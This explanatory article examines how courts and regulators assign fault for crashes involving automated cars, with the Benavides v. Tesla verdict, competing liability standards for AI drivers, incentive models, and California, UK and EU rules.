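If the court treats the case as negligence, the jury compares the braking with what a careful human driver would have done. The video shows a bag on an otherwise clear road, and jurors know that careful drivers don't make an emergency stop for a bag. They can find the braking careless without learning how the software works, then weigh it against the tailgating and split the fault by percentage.

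In a product case under the risk-utility test, the driver needs experts who can propose a better design. They might say the software should be more certain of an obstacle before it brakes hard. Suppose this change would prevent 40 rear-end crashes a year across the fleet but cause three collisions with pedestrians whom the software mistook for debris. A jury could reasonably prefer the existing design, and the driver would recover nothing, even though braking for the bag was bad driving. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about Tesla's cars, saying that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make them brake for phantom threats and get hit from behind.

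The result could change again under the consumer-expectations test, because few people expect a car to make an emergency stop for a bag.

In most states, the driver's own carelessness reduces the award in either kind of case. But in the product case, the jury must compare a few seconds of tailgating with a design decision engineers may have made years earlier, so a 40% share for the company would mean something different from a 40% share for a careless human driver. This is another reason not to add up such percentages in a safety statistic.

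### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury made this kind of comparison in Benavides v. Tesla. The case concerned Autopilot, so it is evidence about supervised automation rather than driverless operation.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

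The car was approaching a T-junction. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The evidence against McGee was very strong. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Both sides accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. When courts still looked for a single legal cause, these facts might have ended the case.

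The evidence against Tesla mostly concerned what it had done before the crash. Its manual described Autopilot's steering feature as only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months McGee had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. The claimants said the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

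Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and misrepresentation claims but let a jury decide the design and warning claims. She wrote that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) had argued for this kind of shared responsibility a year earlier, on the grounds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply and that partial automation leads drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash.

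In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, 33% on Tesla and none on the two people McGee hit, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) breaks down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share is about $42.6 million. McGee will not pay the rest under this verdict because he was not a defendant. The claimants had already sued him and settled, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*.

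The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, notes that Florida did not divide punitive damages by fault, so Tesla owes the full amount. As a result, Tesla owes about 74% of the total award, although the jury found it only 33% responsible.

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025). After losing, it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards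 deter innovation, Electrek reports.

The table shows what Tesla would owe if the courts accepted some of these arguments.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment as it stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
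| Lower compensation, as Tesla proposes, and no punitive damages | $22.8m | $0 | $22.8m |

The total varies more than tenfold while Tesla's share of the fault stays at 33%. Even that share is weak evidence of how well Autopilot drove, because only one of the missing features, automatic braking, concerns the car's own response to the road. The first two concern where people could use the system and how closely they had to supervise it.

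No public verdict or settlement from 2026 appears to divide fault between a driverless car's operator and a human driver. Changing Lanes says Waymo has never lost a verdict like Benavides because it accepts responsibility in advance for how its system drives. That may be good for injured people, but a settled claim gives researchers no percentage of fault and other courts no ruling to follow. Tesla also settles some cases, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one from September.

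### Three standards for a computer driver

With few rulings to rely on, legal scholars have proposed different ways to judge an AI that drives alone.

Koopman and Widen, a law professor, would hold the AI to the standard of a reasonable human driver and make the manufacturer liable for the AI's negligence. They argue elsewhere that this would make ordinary claims practical, because someone with a damaged car can't afford a lawsuit about software design. It would also let courts use the traffic rules and habits that other road users already depend on.

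In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott argues that strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. If a company can show that its computer is generally safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge the computer's actions under negligence instead. Once such machines are common, the standard would become what a reasonable computer would have done. Abbott would eventually hold human drivers to that standard too, so a person could be liable for a crash that only a computer could have avoided.

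*A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld, 2017) keeps product liability but judges the design by the whole fleet's performance. Because the same software drives every car, Geistfeld treats the fleet much like a single driver with a very long record. If testing shows that the fleet is safe enough and the maker warns people about the remaining risk, the maker would not be liable for a crash in which the system worked as designed, but would still be liable if the system malfunctioned.

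Two hypothetical cases show where these standards differ. In one, a robotaxi from a fleet that causes 80% fewer crashes than human drivers hits a parked trailer in daylight because its software misclassifies a mural on the trailer as open road. No attentive human would have hit it. In the other, a driver runs a red light, and a robotaxi brakes in time to avoid a collision that most human drivers would have had.

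The AI avoided the crash at the red light, so there is nothing to sue over. The AI's skill appears only in its fleet's record, which counts directly in the AI's favour under Geistfeld's approach. The standards differ more if another company's AI later fails to stop in the same situation.

| Standard | AI hits the trailer | Another AI fails to stop for the red-light runner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human driver | Liable | Not liable |
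| Reasonable computer | Liable, unless a reasonable computer would also have hit it | Liable if a reasonable computer would have stopped |
| Fleet-wide performance | Not liable if the fleet is safe enough, the maker gave a warning and nothing malfunctioned | Not liable on the same conditions |

The human standard gives the most natural answer for the trailer, but it may be too lenient at the red light. An AI could be blameless under that standard even if it failed to use its ability to see in every direction and react faster than a person. Courts could reduce this problem without a new standard, because American negligence law already lets juries take a person's unusual skill into account.

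The reasonable computer standard would push companies to match better systems, but a court first has to decide which systems to compare. If only two or three companies run driverless cars, one of them may be far ahead of the others. If all of their systems fail to recognize painted trailers, a court that compares them only with each other might excuse the mistake.

Geistfeld's approach depends heavily on what counts as a malfunction. This kind of software learns from examples, so nobody wrote code telling the AI to treat murals as open road. If a court calls every bizarre mistake a malfunction, the fleet's record protects the company very little, but if it calls the mistake a limitation of a safe design, the person in the trailer may recover nothing from the company.

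### Should a good record excuse a single crash?

The best argument for treating a fleet's record as a defence is that a jury sees the person who was hurt but not the people the technology kept from being hurt. If an AI prevents eight crashes and causes two of a new kind, its design may look terrible in court and still be the best available. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, cite a warning that juries may treat such distinctive failures as defects even if the cars are safer overall. Companies might then hold back technology that would save lives.

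Human drivers cannot use a good driving record as a defence. A person who has driven for 30 years without a crash still has to pay damages if they carelessly run a red light and injure someone. The rule is partly practical, since someone must bear the loss and the injured person did nothing wrong.

A safe company also benefits from its record without a special defence. If its AI causes a fifth as many crashes per mile as human drivers, and each crash costs the same, the company will pay a fifth as much per mile. Even if it had to pay for every crash, it would pay more than human drivers only if juries awarded more than five times as much per crash. Some awards could be that large, so the company's safety record seems a better argument against excessive punitive damages than against paying compensation.

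If a good overall safety record were a full defence, companies would also have less reason to fix rare mistakes. Suppose a $2 million software change would prevent ten crashes a year that cost $500,000 each. A company that has to pay for each crash would save $5 million a year in damages, a net gain of $3 million in the first year. If its record excused the crashes, it would owe no damages with or without the change, so making the change would leave it $2 million worse off.

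An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They also quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In their view, being at least as safe as human drivers overall is necessary but not enough.

Courts would also have to decide how good the record must be, and Koopman and Widen cite very different answers. One influential report supported deploying AI drivers that were only 10% safer than human drivers. A survey-based study suggested that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

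A company's safety record may not apply to the system involved in a crash. An update changes the software in every car at once, so Koopman and Widen warn that one bad update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it. They also note that automatic emergency braking could make a new fleet safer than older cars even if its AI drove worse than a person in the same vehicle. To rely on its record, a company would need to show results for the same software in similar conditions.

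California regulators don't judge driverless cars by their overall safety record alone. In November 2026, the state ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, but even a good freeway record would not show that the cars handled construction zones safely.

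### Do people take less care around cautious machines?

Talley suggests that people may try to outsmart AI cars. A pedestrian who recognises a robotaxi might step out and trust it to stop, and a driver might cut in front of it more readily than in front of a human driver. Liability rules can discourage this behaviour or make it worse.

Suppose keeping a safe gap behind robotaxis costs a driver $300 a year in lost time but cuts the driver's yearly chance of a crash from 1% to 0.2%. If a crash costs $100,000, the gap reduces the expected yearly loss from $1,000 to $200, and this $800 saving is well above the $300 cost. But how much of that saving goes to the driver depends on who pays for the crash.

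| Rule | Driver's yearly cost with a safe gap | Driver's yearly cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| The company always pays | $300 | $0 |
| The company pays, minus 50% if the driver was tailgating | $300 | $500 |
| The company pays only if the AI was careless, and it was not | $500 | $1,000 |

If the company always pays, the driver saves money by tailgating. Reducing the award by more than 30% for the driver's own fault restores the incentive to keep a gap. Real people also want to avoid pain and injury, so full compensation would not make them as careless as the driver in the first row.

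Talley reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Strict liability that ignores the injured person's fault leads people to take too little care. Strict liability that reduces damages for that fault can give both sides the right incentives, and so can ordinary negligence applied to the design.

The two rules still differ in who pays when everyone has been careful. Suppose human drivers injure others in eight crashes over some distance but are careless in only three of them, while an AI has four such crashes over the same distance. If the AI's owner must pay for all four and human drivers pay only for the three careless ones, the AI's owner pays more in damages even though the AI crashes half as often. Talley therefore expects strict liability to discourage people from adopting AI cars.

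Making the AI more cautious can also increase crashes. Suppose a better AI lowers the driver's yearly chance of a crash to 0.35% without a safe gap and 0.1% with one, and the driver bears any loss. The gap now prevents only $250 of expected loss but still costs $300, so the driver stops keeping it. The chance of a crash rises from 0.2% to 0.35%, although the new AI is safer at any distance. An economist might accept this because the driver's total expected cost has fallen from $500 to $350. But the AI's involvement rate in this kind of crash would be 75% higher.

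These are predictions from simple models, not observations of how people behave, but they show why the proper standard of care for people may change. Talley finds that it could rise or fall when people can recognise an AI car. If the AI almost always stops, waiting at the kerb prevents less harm, but if it sometimes fails without warning, waiting becomes more valuable. This matters in California, where new rules require a visible sign that the automated system is driving, according to the law firm Covington.

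### Who answers for the AI under current rules?

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations by an AI driver. Greenberg Traurig says these can cover illegal U-turns, blocked intersections and failures to stop for school buses. A notice can affect the company's permits, but it does not determine who pays after a crash.

The California DMV can also revoke a permit if a company's driving poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the rules don't define the term. The state can therefore judge an AI by both specific violations and overall safety, without saying how to weigh one against the other.

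Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, sets the safety standard at or above that of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself, and a person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for that driving. For injuries, a 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person does not have to prove that the software was defective.

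The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one in some circumstances, which could help someone injured by an AI whose decisions are hard to explain.

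The directive leaves national traffic law in place. Roussou and colleagues explain that each country still decides the duties of owners and drivers, while compulsory insurance compensates victims. Germany, for example, holds a car's owner strictly liable, and the owner or insurer can then seek a contribution from the manufacturer.

Level 3 cars remain the hardest to fit into these rules, because the AI can prompt a human to take over. Roussou and colleagues recommend a safe reaction period after the prompt, during which fault would not shift to the human. Without one, a company could hand over control moments before a crash and blame the human.
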